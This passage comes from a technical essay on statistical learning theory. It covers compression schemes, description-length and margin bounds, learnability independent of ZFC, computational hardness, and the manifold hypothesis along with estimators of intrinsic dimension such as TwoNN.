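In the new scheme, most of the retained examples are stored without their labels. These unlabeled examples divide the class into groups whose members agree on all of them. The first member of each group, in an order fixed beforehand, becomes a voter. A smaller set of labeled examples determines the voters' weights, and the rebuilt rule is the weighted majority, which need not belong to the class. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) shows that a bounded number of examples also suffices when the rule must belong to the class, but its bound is exponential, and it confirms that the proportional bound "remains open". No yes/no class is known to need more than V labeled examples, but *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2024) rules out one approach to proving that none does. Floyd and Warmuth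 had suggested enlarging each class to a better-behaved one that is easy to compress. For some classes, however, any such enlargement has a VC dimension exponential in V.

These results come closest to proving that whatever can be learned is simple, but only relative to the class. The procedure that rebuilds the rule from the retained examples is given the class in advance, and that information isn't counted toward the compressed size. Each retained example can also be large. In the hospital example, five retained patients would come with 50,000 measurements, and the rebuilt rule could depend on all of them.

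The equivalence also fails beyond yes/no labels. Cai and colleagues cite a learnable class with infinitely many possible labels that has no compression scheme of bounded size. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) gives an example in robust learning, where predictions must stay correct despite small malicious changes to the input.

### Predictors that fit in K bits

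A compression scheme may also retain no examples and put the whole rule into the extra bits. That leads to an older guarantee, based on description length. Fix a code before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every yes/no predictor that the code can write in K bits has an error on fresh data that exceeds its error on the training data by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

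The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For one predictor chosen in advance, the probability that n examples understate its error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). There are at most 2^K predictors with K-bit descriptions, so the probability that the examples understate the error of at least one of them by more than t is at most 2^K e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula.

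With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap between training error and error on fresh data is at most about 0.019 for a 1,000-bit predictor. If its training error is 5%, its error on fresh data is at most about 6.9%. For a 100,000-bit predictor the gap is at most about 0.19. Beyond about 2.9 million bits the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, because an error rate can't be higher than 1.

A short description ensures that training error is a fair guide to future error, but training error can be a fair guide even when the description is long. If we take an accurate 1,000-bit rule that applies to 10³⁰ equally likely inputs and reverse its answer on ten million of them picked at random, describing the altered rule takes more than 700 million bits. The bound then guarantees nothing, even though the rule's error has changed by at most 10⁻²³.

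If a short predictor has very low error, the truth agrees with a short rule on nearly all the inputs that occur. In this case step 5 of the argument holds, in the sense of description length, but only because the predictor is short. Accuracy alone would not support the conclusion. The formula also does not cover everything a compression scheme can do. A fixed number of bits can specify only finitely many rules, while one retained example can specify a threshold anywhere on a continuous scale.

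### Classes and single functions

Learnability is a property of a class of functions. A class containing only one function is trivially learnable because its VC dimension is zero, but that function also belongs to the class of all functions, which cannot be learned. Whether blood pressure is learnable therefore depends on the class it is placed in, and the hospital's success cannot show that it is learnable by itself.

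The hospital can establish how accurate its predictor is, regardless of the predictor's size. Suppose it sets aside 10,000 patients, trains on others, and tests the finished predictor once. With 95% confidence, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the error on those 10,000 patients, whether the predictor is a one-line formula or a network with a billion weights. This is the K-bit bound with K = 0, because the predictor was fixed before anyone looked at the test patients. If the hospital tests 1,000 predictors on the same patients and reports the best, the margin widens to 2.2 points.

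Showing that a class contains no good predictor is much harder than showing that it contains one. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) studies what can be inferred from data about the lowest error in a class, without assumptions about the distribution. If no member fits the sample perfectly, there is always a positive lower bound. For example, 5% of the lowest training error is a valid bound with 95% confidence. But if the class is rich enough to fit any N data points, where N is much larger than the square of the sample size n, any valid procedure reports a positive lower bound with probability at most α + n²/(2N), where α is the permitted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples, N = 100 million and α = 0.05, this is 5.5%, barely above the 5% achieved by ignoring the data and reporting a positive bound at random.

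The proof uses an artificial world that consists of N data points drawn from the real one. Some member of the class fits all N points, so a perfect predictor exists in the artificial world. A sample of 1,000 from that world almost never contains the same point twice, and a sample without repeats looks exactly like one from the real world. No procedure can tell the two worlds apart, so none can safely rule out a perfect predictor. For weighted sums judged by squared error, this limit applies as soon as D is much larger than n. The records of 100 patients therefore cannot rule out that some weighted sum of the 10,000 measurements predicts blood pressure perfectly.

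Success with such a rich class tells us little about the truth, because a class that can fit almost anything contains a good approximation to almost any truth. The success must come from how the method chose among the class's members. *Structure discovery in PAC-learning by random projections* (Kabán and Reeve, 2024) gives an example of a rule that fits the training data perfectly but fails on new data. In hospital terms, each patient's first measurement is +1 or −1, exactly one other measurement has the same value, and the rest are zero. The outcome is high if the first measurement is +1. A weighted sum can get all 100 training patients right with a weight of −1 on the first measurement, +2 on every other measurement that was nonzero in the training data, and 0 on the rest. This rule is wrong for any new patient whose second nonzero measurement was always zero in training. With 10,000 measurements,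 its error is at least 99%.

The true rule is as simple as possible, the class contains it, and the fitted rule matches the data perfectly, yet its predictions fail. Another method, given the same class and the same patients, could choose the rule that separates the high and low groups by the widest margin. That rule would put nearly all its weight on the first measurement and make no errors.

A single success is evidence that the truth suits the method's inductive bias, and this evidence can be strong. If a yes/no model correctly predicts the outcomes of at least 90 of 100 new patients, luck is not a serious explanation, because the probability of this would be about 10⁻¹⁷ if the outcomes were coin flips. Several kinds of pattern could still explain the success, and the method's bias determines which are likely. If nearest neighbours predicts well, patients with similar records probably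 have similar outcomes. If the lasso predicts well, a few measurements probably carry most of the information, either because the outcome depends on them or because they are proxies for hidden factors. If a method's bias is poorly understood, its success is harder to interpret.

### Wide margins in unlimited dimensions

Some learning methods succeed even when the VC dimension is infinite. One of them chooses the rule that separates two groups of inputs most widely. Each rule splits the inputs, rescaled to length 1, with a flat boundary through the origin, and its margin, γ, is the distance from that boundary to the closest input.

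The perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, finds such a boundary by keeping a vector of weights that starts at zero. Whenever the current weights misclassify an example, it adds the example to the weights if the label is positive and subtracts it if the label is negative. Suppose some boundary separates the data with margin γ. Every correction then moves the weights at least γ further in the direction perpendicular to that boundary, so after M corrections the weights have a length of at least Mγ. Each correction also adds at most 1 to the squared length, because it happens only when the current weights point the wrong way for that example. The length is therefore at most √M. Both can be true only if

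$$M \le \frac{1}{\gamma^2}$$

This argument does not depend on the number of measurements. With a margin of 0.1, the perceptron stops after at most 100 corrections, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or infinitely many. The final rule is a sum of the examples that triggered corrections, so it can be rebuilt from those examples alone. The counting argument for compression then guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most about 0.8% when there are 100,000 examples.

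This is consistent with the VC theorem, which requires success under every distribution, because the margin argument covers only distributions in which the two groups are well separated. For such problems, though, V is the wrong measure to use. A wide margin also doesn't imply that few measurements matter. Rotating the inputs and the boundary together leaves the margin unchanged, so a rule that weighs all 10,000 measurements equally can have the same margin and guarantee as a rule that uses only one.

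Data can still have low-dimensional structure in a broader sense. Kabán and Reeve show that if the margin is wide, projecting the inputs onto a modest number of random directions usually keeps the groups separable. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. They derive similar guarantees from the intrinsic dimension of the data, how quickly its variation falls off across directions, and the size of the coefficients. Any of these can replace D in an error bound.

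A class can also have a small VC dimension but offer no useful margin. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) examines the limits of kernel methods, which map inputs into a new space and look for a flat boundary there. It measures a class by how few dimensions, or how small the coefficients, can be when a single map must work for every rule in the class. One example is the class of rules on D yes-or-no measurements that each answer yes if an odd number of the measurements in a chosen subset are positive. This class has V = D, and solving linear equations usually identifies the right subset from slightly more than D noise-free examples. But Jürgen Forster proved that a map that turns all of these rules into flat boundaries needs at least 2^(D/2) dimensions, which is about 10¹⁵ for D = 100.

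### Learning problems that no dimension describes

The VC theorem assumes that the labels are yes or no and that the method must work for every distribution of inputs. The second condition is unrealistic, since analysts often know something about their inputs. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) describes attempts to find a similar theorem for distributions that belong to a known family. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai conjectured one in 1991, Dudley and others refuted it, and results since then have been mostly negative.

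For other problems, researchers have proved that no counterpart can exist. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner who sees random draws from an unknown distribution that puts all its probability on countably many numbers between 0 and 1. The learner must name a finite set of numbers that contains nearly all of the probability. Whether any method can do this reliably depends on how many numbers there are between 0 and 1.

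Ben-David and colleagues reduce the learning problem to a game. Alice holds a finite set of points and sends Bob a few of them. Bob must reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are whole numbers, Alice sends the largest, and Bob replies with every whole number up to it. Mathematicians write the infinite sizes in order as ℵ₀ (the size of the whole numbers), ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. Ben-David and colleagues prove that k points are enough exactly when the set of possible points is smaller than ℵₖ. If the set of numbers between 0 and 1 has size ℵ₁, two points are enough. If its size exceeds ℵₖ for every finite k, no fixed number of points is enough, and the learning problem is unsolvable.

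The standard axioms of mathematics, known as ZFC, do not determine which of these is true. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the size of the continuum is independent of ZFC, and the independence of the learning problem follows from their result. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, calls the problem "independent" and reserves "undecidable" for questions that no computer program can settle. Some questions about ordinary yes/no classification are undecidable in that sense. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) constructs classes whose VC dimension is finite exactly when a given program never halts, and others whose VC dimension is finite exactly when it does, so no general procedure can determine whether a class is learnable.

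Ben-David and colleagues conclude that no dimension like V can characterize learnability in their problem. Any lower bound on V can be shown with a finite set of points and the predictors that label them in every way. That evidence doesn't depend on the size of the continuum, but whether their problem is learnable does. They concede that the case may not arise in practice. Even here, learnability is still linked to compression, because the problem is learnable exactly when Alice and Bob have a winning strategy.

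*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) gives a similar case in which V is only 2. The learner sees only positive examples, must return a member of the class and may not make random choices. ZFC does not settle whether a learner can succeed under these restrictions, although one allowed to make random choices provably can. This happens only with extraordinarily large sets of inputs. On every countable set, three combinatorial conditions determine whether a learner can succeed without random choices.

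Suppose a learner sees draws from an unknown distribution in a known class and must output a close approximation to that distribution. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, prove that no dimension determines how many draws this takes. For learnable classes of yes/no functions, the number of examples needed always has the form V/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so the classes differ only in V, their VC dimension. For classes of distributions, the number of draws can grow arbitrarily fast as the permitted error shrinks.

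The proof is a short diagonal argument. If a whole-number dimension existed, each of its values 1, 2, 3 and so on would come with a function that bounds the draws needed to reach an error of 1/m. A new function whose value at m is one more than the largest of the first m bounds at m eventually exceeds every one of these bounds. But some learnable class needs at least as many draws as this new function gives, so no value of the dimension fits that class. *No Scale Sensitive Dimension for Distribution Learning* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2026) extends the negative answer to dimensions that may vary with the accuracy demanded.

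### Short rules that are infeasible to learn

All these results concern the number of examples and ignore computing time. A method that tries every member of a class counts as a successful learner even if it would take longer than the age of the universe. Cryptography relies on this gap between the examples needed and the computing time needed. A pseudorandom function takes an input and a secret key of, say, 128 bits, and returns a yes or a no. Anyone who has the key can compute the answer almost instantly. Without the key, no feasible computation can distinguish the answers from coin flips, even if it can query the function on many inputs. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build such functions. Their security depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

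These functions are statistically easy to learn. There are only 2¹²⁸ keys, so V is at most 128. With 10,000 examples, any key that agrees with all of them has an error below 1%, with 95% confidence. But finding such a key is hard. Checking every key at 10¹⁸ per second would take about ten trillion years, and if the function is secure, there is no shortcut. A learner that predicted new answers noticeably better than chance could be used to distinguish the function from coin flips. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that, under similar assumptions, no efficient method can learn all small logical formulas, whatever form its predictor takes.

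A short description is not enough to make a truth learnable in practice. If someone has trained an accurate predictor on a real computer, the truth must also have a regularity that a feasible computation can find. If training fails, the outcome could be patternless or could follow a formula with a 128-bit key, and no feasible test of the data would distinguish the two.

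## Learning when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface

Feasible methods can exploit one kind of regularity that lies in the inputs alone. The lower bounds for smooth functions assume that inputs can fall anywhere in a D-dimensional cube, but real inputs are rarely spread throughout it. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, illustrate this with 72 grayscale photographs of a car, taken every five degrees around a circle. Each photograph has 384 × 288 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 110,592 dimensions. But as with the rotated scan of a handwritten 3, a single angle determines the picture, so the 72 points lie along a closed curve.

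This curve is a one-dimensional manifold. Every small patch of a d-dimensional manifold looks like a slightly bent piece of flat d-dimensional space, and d is its intrinsic dimension. If the camera could also move up and down, the photographs would form a two-dimensional surface.

The car's curve bends through many of the 110,592 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, needs 20 directions to account for 91.5% of the variation among the photographs. The photographs form an irregular, twisted loop when plotted along the first three. Counting the directions PCA needs therefore overstates the intrinsic dimension of curved data.

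### Counting the points in a small ball

Every camera angle is within 2.5 degrees of one of the 72 already photographed, and this would still be true if the camera had a hundred times as many pixels. Each extra coordinate on the surface, however, multiplies the number of examples needed. Covering 72 angles at each of 72 heights takes 5,184 photographs, and adding 72 directions of light takes 373,248.

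The same count gives a rate. Suppose n examples evenly cover a d-dimensional surface of size 1, and a method predicts by averaging the outcomes of all examples within a distance r of the new input. Leaving constants aside, the ball of radius r contains about n·r^d examples. If the noise has variance 1, averaging leaves a squared error of 1/(n·r^d). If the true function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, using neighbours instead of the input itself adds a squared error of at most r². A small r makes the noise term large, and a large r makes the other term large. The two are equal when r = n^(-1/(2+d)), and the error is then of order

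$$n^{-2/(2+d)}$$

This is Stone's rate for s = 1 with d in place of D. For smoother functions, methods that fit a low-degree polynomial in each ball achieve the rate n^(-2s/(2s+d)). With a million examples and s = 1, the error is about 0.001 on a two-dimensional surface, 0.29 on a 20-dimensional one, and 0.87 if the inputs fill a 200-dimensional cube.

The analyst doesn't need to know where the surface is, because the method measures distances in all D variables, and over short distances the straight line between two points on a smooth surface is nearly as long as the path along it. The analyst doesn't need to know d either, since they can try several values of r on held-out examples and keep the best.

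If nearest neighbours predicts well from a million examples with 200 variables, that is evidence that either the inputs occupy far fewer than 200 dimensions or the outcome hardly changes along most of them. Accuracy alone doesn't show which is true, but an analyst can check the first using only the inputs.

### Proofs for particular methods

Peter Bickel and Bo Li showed in 2007 that ordinary local polynomial regression achieves the rate for d dimensions when the inputs lie on or close to a smooth d-dimensional manifold. This is surprising because a linear fit in 200 variables has 201 coefficients, while a small ball may contain only 50 examples. The method still works on a two-dimensional surface because the examples in the ball vary in only about two directions. The data cannot determine the slopes in the other directions, but those slopes hardly affect the predictions because new inputs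 lie on the same surface.

In 2011 Samory Kpotufe proved a similar result for nearest neighbours that allows the intrinsic dimension to differ from place to place. The main condition is that halving the radius of a ball divides the probability inside it by no more than about 2^d, where d is the local intrinsic dimension. This replaces the assumption that the surface is smooth with a direct assumption about how the number of points in a ball shrinks with its radius.

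*Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) uses a still weaker notion of dimension for deep networks, the Minkowski dimension. It measures how fast the number of boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. The Koch curve, a jagged fractal drawn in the plane, needs four times as many boxes each time their side shrinks by a factor of three, so its dimension is log 4/log 3, or about 1.26. Nakada and Imaizumi prove that deep networks learn functions on any set of Minkowski dimension d at the rate n^(-2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case.

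In their proof, Nakada and Imaizumi cover the data with about r^(-d) small boxes and build a small network for each box that approximates a polynomial there. Combining these networks one after another would make the whole network deeper with each box, so they sort the boxes into a fixed number of groups in which no two boxes touch, add up the networks within each group, and take the largest of the group totals.

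They regard the wider range of sets as an advantage of deep networks over kernel methods, whose known guarantees require smooth manifolds or conditions like Kpotufe's. But a much cruder method, which divides the space into boxes of side r and predicts the average outcome in each, also works on jagged sets. The noise adds an error of about the number of occupied boxes divided by n, which is r^(-d)/n for any set of Minkowski dimension d. For functions with s = 1, this method achieves the same rate as deep networks, so the ability to handle fractals comes from counting boxes and doesn't depend on depth.

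The guarantee for deep networks has other limits. The bound on the number of parameters contains the factor D^d, which is about 4 × 10³⁷ for images of 784 pixels with d = 13. Networks probably need far fewer parameters, but the theorem doesn't show this. The theorem also applies to the network that minimizes the training error among all networks of a limited size, which training by small steps may not find. The best number of parameters W balances the approximation error against the error from fitting W parameters to n examples, and is about n^(d/(2s+d)). With a million examples, d = 4 and s = 2, that is around 1,000 parameters, whereas modern networks often have more parameters than examples. The theorem also requires the inputs to lie exactly on the low-dimensional set. Even slight noise in every pixel gives the set a Minkowski dimension of D, because the definition uses arbitrarily small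 boxes.

Low intrinsic dimension can also reduce the amount of computation needed. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Huang, Wei and Chen proved in 2024 that the number of steps needed grows nearly in proportion to the intrinsic dimension of the data, not to D, provided the model's estimates of the noise are accurate. The result covers generating images after training and does not bound the number of training examples needed.

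### A statistical model that produces manifolds

In the car example, the low dimension has an obvious physical cause. Whiteley and colleagues, who presented their paper to the Royal Statistical Society in October 2025, wanted an explanation that would apply equally to cameras, cells and weather. Their Latent Metric Space model describes a table of data with one row per observation and one column per variable:

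$$Y_{ij} = X_j(Z_i) + \sigma E_{ij}$$

Z_i is the hidden position of observation i, drawn at random from some space, independently of the other observations. X_j is a random function that turns a position into a value of variable j. E_ij is noise with variance 1, and σ sets its size. For the car, the hidden position is the camera angle, and X_j describes how the brightness of pixel j changes as the camera moves around the car. The functions need only satisfy a mild continuity condition.

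The geometry comes from the correlations between positions. For two positions z and z′, let K(z, z′) be the expected product X_j(z)·X_j(z′), averaged over all variables. A classical theorem assigns to each position z a vector φ(z), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that K(z, z′) is the inner product of φ(z) and φ(z′). The vectors φ(z) for all positions together form a surface, M. Whiteley and colleagues prove that each row of the table is a random linear projection of its φ(Z_i), plus noise. If there are many variables and they are not too dependent on one another, then for two different observations i and k

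$$\frac{1}{D}\,\|Y_i-Y_k\|^2 \;\approx\; \|\phi(Z_i)-\phi(Z_k)\|^2 + 2\sigma^2$$

The noise adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it hardly affects which observations are closest to each other. The data therefore don't have to be near a surface in the ordinary sense. With σ = 0.1 and 110,592 variables, the noise moves each point about 33 units, but the shape of M is still visible in the distances.

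M has the same topology as the hidden space exactly when any two positions differ in the value of at least one variable. A loop of camera angles then gives a loop of photographs. The condition fails for a plain round vase, which looks the same from every side, so the loop of photographs shrinks to a point. If K also depends only on the distance between z and z′ whenever they are close, lengths along M are proportional to lengths in the hidden space. If K is smooth, most of M lies near a flat subspace of few dimensions, which explains why PCA works well even on curved data.

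Whiteley and colleagues also prove that PCA recovers the positions φ(Z_i), up to a rotation, with a largest error of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{n}{D}}$$

They assume that the functions X_j are independent, that φ has a fixed, finite number of coordinates, and that D grows faster than n. With 100 observations, ignoring constants, the error is 0.2 for 10,000 variables and 0.11 for a million. Additional variables help here because each one depends on the same hidden position, so the signal grows with D. In the earlier problem of telling two groups of patients apart, extra variables made the task harder because the total strength of the signal stayed fixed.

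To try the model on real data, Whiteley and colleagues reduced each dataset with PCA, connected nearby points, and compared the result with what they knew about the source. For the photographs, their procedure kept 11 directions. A topological test found a single loop, and distances along it were nearly proportional to differences in camera angle. For 5,000 flatworm cells, each with measurements of 5,821 genes, the points formed a tree that largely matched how specialized cells are known to develop from stem cells.

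The match was weaker for the temperatures of 265 towns on 1,450 days. The shortest path through the data from Tallinn to Tripoli passed through Sweden, Norway, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, France again and Italy. It would have run roughly south if distances in the data had followed geography. Whiteley and colleagues conjecture that the Alps and the seas may disrupt the correlations. They present all three analyses as exploratory, without formal tests.

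The model explains why data generated from a few hidden coordinates have a low dimension, but not why there should be so few. It also allows a hidden space with a thousand dimensions, and the data would then have a thousand too.

Whiteley and colleagues argue that their model is fairly general because it resembles a theorem by David Aldous. By this theorem, if reordering the rows or columns of an infinite random table never changes its distribution, each entry is a function of four random numbers between 0 and 1: one for the whole table, one for the row, one for the column and one for the entry itself. Each row then has only one hidden coordinate, but the function may be so irregular that this coordinate encodes any amount of information, much as the digits of one number can hold the digits of a thousand others. A small number of coordinates therefore restricts the data only if the data change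 continuously with them, which is why the continuity condition matters.

### What the discussants questioned

In *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, a comment published by the Royal Statistical Society, Wang (2025) praised the model for deriving low-dimensional geometry from correlations instead of assuming it. He also asked whether the model is a mechanistic explanation of manifolds or mainly a flexible way to represent them. The resemblance to Aldous's theorem supports the second view, since a form that fits almost any reorderable table explains little by itself. Any explanatory power the model has comes from its stronger assumptions, that the hidden space has few dimensions and that K is smooth. These can fail, and one of the strongest, that K depends only on geographical distance, apparently does in the temperature data. Wang asked how much the conclusions suffer when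 assumptions fail, and whether parts of the model can be tested on finite samples.

The assumption that hidden positions are independent excludes data that follow the same people or towns over time. *Sanna Passino and Heard's contribution to the Discussion* proposes a version in which each individual moves along a path in the hidden space. In a simulation, 1,000 individuals moved on a torus (the surface of a ring) for 30 time steps, with 50 variables measured at each step. PCA on the combined data preserved the distances between points fairly well, which suggests that independence may not be essential. Sanna Passino and Heard asked where the proofs rely on independence.

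*Alberto Bordino and Olga Klopp's contribution to the Discussion* examines a step of the data analysis that rescales every observation to the same length. This removes differences in overall strength, such as brightness between photographs, but it can change which points are neighbours if unwanted variation is stronger in some directions than in others. When Bordino and Klopp equalized the variation across directions before repeating the temperature analysis, the path from Tallinn to Tripoli came out closer to the geographical route. Part of the original path's detour may therefore come from the processing rather than from mountains and seas, which makes it hard to infer climate from the shape of the data.

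### Predictable sequences

Yi Ma and his co-authors connect low dimension to predictability over time. Suppose a fixed rule determines each number in a sequence from the d numbers before it:

$$x_{t+d} = F(x_t, x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+d-1})$$

If we cut the sequence into segments of D numbers, with D larger than d, the first d numbers in each segment determine the rest. So if F is smooth, every possible segment lies on a d-dimensional surface in D-dimensional space.

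For example, if the frequency of a pure musical tone is known, any two successive values determine the next, because x_{t+1} = c·x_t − x_{t−1}, where the constant c depends only on the frequency. All segments of 1,000 values therefore lie in a plane, whatever the tone's loudness and starting point. If the frequency differs from tone to tone, working out c requires a third value, and the segments lie on a curved three-dimensional surface.

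The derivation depends on the rule being exact. If a little new noise enters at every step, segments can deviate from the surface in all D directions, even if the best predictor uses only the latest value. The segments still lie near the surface if the noise is small and its effects don't build up, but long segments can end up far from it if the effects build up, as in a random walk.

The argument shows that an order-d rule produces d-dimensional data, but not that an analyst can find the rule from samples. The rule F is a function of d variables, and if we know only that it is smooth, learning it takes as many examples as learning any other smooth function of d variables. The argument also doesn't show that data follow an exact rule whenever a predictor does well on a finite sample of them.

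*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai, Ma and colleagues (2026), takes low-dimensional data as its main assumption. It presents learning a low-dimensional distribution in a high-dimensional space as the common problem of almost all modern machine learning, and treats PCA, image denoising and deep networks as different ways of finding and using such structure. This unifies methods that were developed separately, but a reader who doubts that the data have low dimension will have to look for evidence elsewhere, in measurements of real data.

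### What a small d leaves unsolved

Learning can require an impractical number of examples even when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. With s = 2, a squared error of 0.01 requires 10¹² examples on a 20-dimensional surface, the same as on a 20-dimensional cube, however many pixels the images have. As on the cube, greater smoothness reduces this number, to 10³ if the function has 20 bounded derivatives. A method that succeeds with a few thousand examples on such a surface must be exploiting something besides the surface, such as the function being very smooth or depending on only a few of the 20 coordinates.

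Finding the surface first doesn't avoid the need for a number of examples that grows exponentially with the surface's dimension d. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, cite results showing that locating a smooth surface to within ε takes on the order of ε^(-d/2)·log(1/ε) examples, regardless of the dimension D of the surrounding space. With ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, the formula gives about 23 examples for d = 2 and 23 billion for d = 20.

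The shape of the surface also matters. Suppose the surface is a sheet of paper rolled into a scroll, and the outcome changes along the paper. Two points on adjacent layers are close in space but far apart along the sheet, so a method that averages over a ball wider than the gap mixes unrelated outcomes. Geometers describe this with the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, and two parallel sheets 2 apart have a reach of 1. A local method needs balls that are smaller than the reach but still contain examples. With a reach of 0.1, that takes at least about 100 examples for d = 2 and about 10²⁰ for d = 20.

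The calculation with the ball also assumed a surface of size 1. A surface of size V needs V times as many examples for the same accuracy, and V can be enormous even when d = 1. For example, a sequence can follow the rule that each number is 4x(1 − x), where x is the number before it. The rule has order 1, so all segments of 30 numbers lie on a single curve. But as the first number goes from 0 to 1, the last one swings between 0 and 1 about 540 million times, so the curve is at least 540 million units long, too long to cover closely with examples. The sequence is low-dimensional and perfectly predictable from one step to the next, but the first number is useless for guessing the thirtieth unless it is known to about nine decimal places.

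Kiani and colleagues turn these considerations into theorems about the computing time needed to learn targets that are themselves neural networks, with limited width and weights. Their favourable result assumes that d is fixed and that a number of examples polynomial in D and 1/ε is enough to put an example within ε of nearly every point on the surface. Learning is then feasible because a network with limited weights cannot change too steeply, so copying the outcome of the nearest example is enough. Surfaces that curve inward everywhere, as a sphere does, can qualify because they close up on themselves and so cannot grow too large. Even when learning is feasible in this sense, the number of examples can be impractically large. If the network changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, an error of 0.1 requires examples within 0.01 of every input, which means about 10⁴⁰ examples on a 20-dimensional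 surface of size 1.

The hardness result limits how sharply the surface may bend, but not how large it may be. It uses curves (d = 1) that pass through exponentially many corner regions of the D-dimensional cube, which has 2^D of them, or about 10³⁰ for D = 100. On these curves, learning even networks with one hidden layer can be exponentially hard. This can happen even when the curves bend gently, because the construction works for any reach that grows more slowly than √D, the length of the cube's diagonal. If the reach grows faster than √D, the surface falls into the favourable class, so √D is nearly the exact boundary between the two cases.

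As with pseudorandom functions, the hardness is mainly computational. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine which networks of limited size predict well, but finding one is hard. One version of the result relies on similar cryptographic assumptions. Another covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, as most gradient-based training does. A classic task on which these algorithms fail is finding the right subset of measurements in the odd-number rules described earlier, because every useful average is nearly the same for every subset. Solving linear equations does find the subset, so this version of the result does not rule out every method.

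Kiani and colleagues conclude that the manifold hypothesis alone does not guarantee that neural networks can learn. They think real data probably fall between their two cases, with an intrinsic dimension that varies from region to region. They leave open whether such data are always learnable.

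## How the dimension of real data is measured, and what the measurements show

The guarantees for data near a surface depend on the surface's dimension d. Nobody knows the surface for photographs or sentences, so researchers have to estimate d from the sample. Most of their estimates use the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours.

### Dimension from nearest-neighbour distances

Take a data point and draw a ball around it that just reaches its second-nearest neighbour, at distance r₂. Suppose the data spread evenly over the region inside the ball. The nearest neighbour, at distance r₁, is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The probability that it lies within a smaller ball of radius r₂/x is the ratio of the two volumes. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so

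$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

On a curve, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, but in 20 dimensions only about one point in a million does. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator of dimension based on this fact. The formula does not include the density of the data, so the density may vary across the dataset, provided it hardly changes within the small ball around each point that contains its two nearest neighbours.

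The formula implies that the logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d. Here are five points with invented distances:

| Point | Nearest neighbour | Second-nearest | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| D | 10 | 15 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| E | 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.693 |

The logarithms average 0.320, so the estimate is 1/0.320, or about 3.1. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses only the middle ratio, here 1.25. Half of all ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), so d is about ln 2/ln 1.25, which is also 3.1. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate.

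Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had published a more general version in 2004. It looks at k neighbours of a point, at distances T₁ up to T_k. Given T_k, the other k − 1 neighbours fall independently and evenly inside the ball, so each ratio T_i/T_k is below u with probability u^d. The log-likelihood of a candidate value d, apart from a constant, is then

$$(k-1)\ln d + d\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_i}{T_k}$$

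and it is largest at

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}$$

If a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are ln(4/2) = 0.693 and ln(4/3) = 0.288. Their average is 0.490, and its reciprocal gives an estimated dimension of about 2.0. With k = 2 the formula reduces to TwoNN at a single point. A larger k makes the estimate less noisy, but it also makes the ball bigger, so the assumption of even density inside it is less plausible.

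Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on artificial data of known dimension. With 2,500 points, it gave 13.9 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space. It gave only 6 for a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, because a few points had very large ratios. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised that estimate to 22.

### Estimates for images and language models

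Facco and colleagues also analysed 598 pictures of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, in which only the pose and the direction of the light vary. The accepted dimension is 3, and TwoNN estimated 3.5. For 1,032 scans of a handwritten 2, with 784 pixels each, TwoNN estimated 13.4, in line with earlier estimates of 12 to 14.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the Levina–Bickel method to standard image datasets. For ImageNet, whose pictures contain about 150,000 numbers each, they estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours of each image the method used. They checked the method on images from a generator whose number of inputs they controlled. They also found that neural networks learned more easily from datasets of lower dimension.

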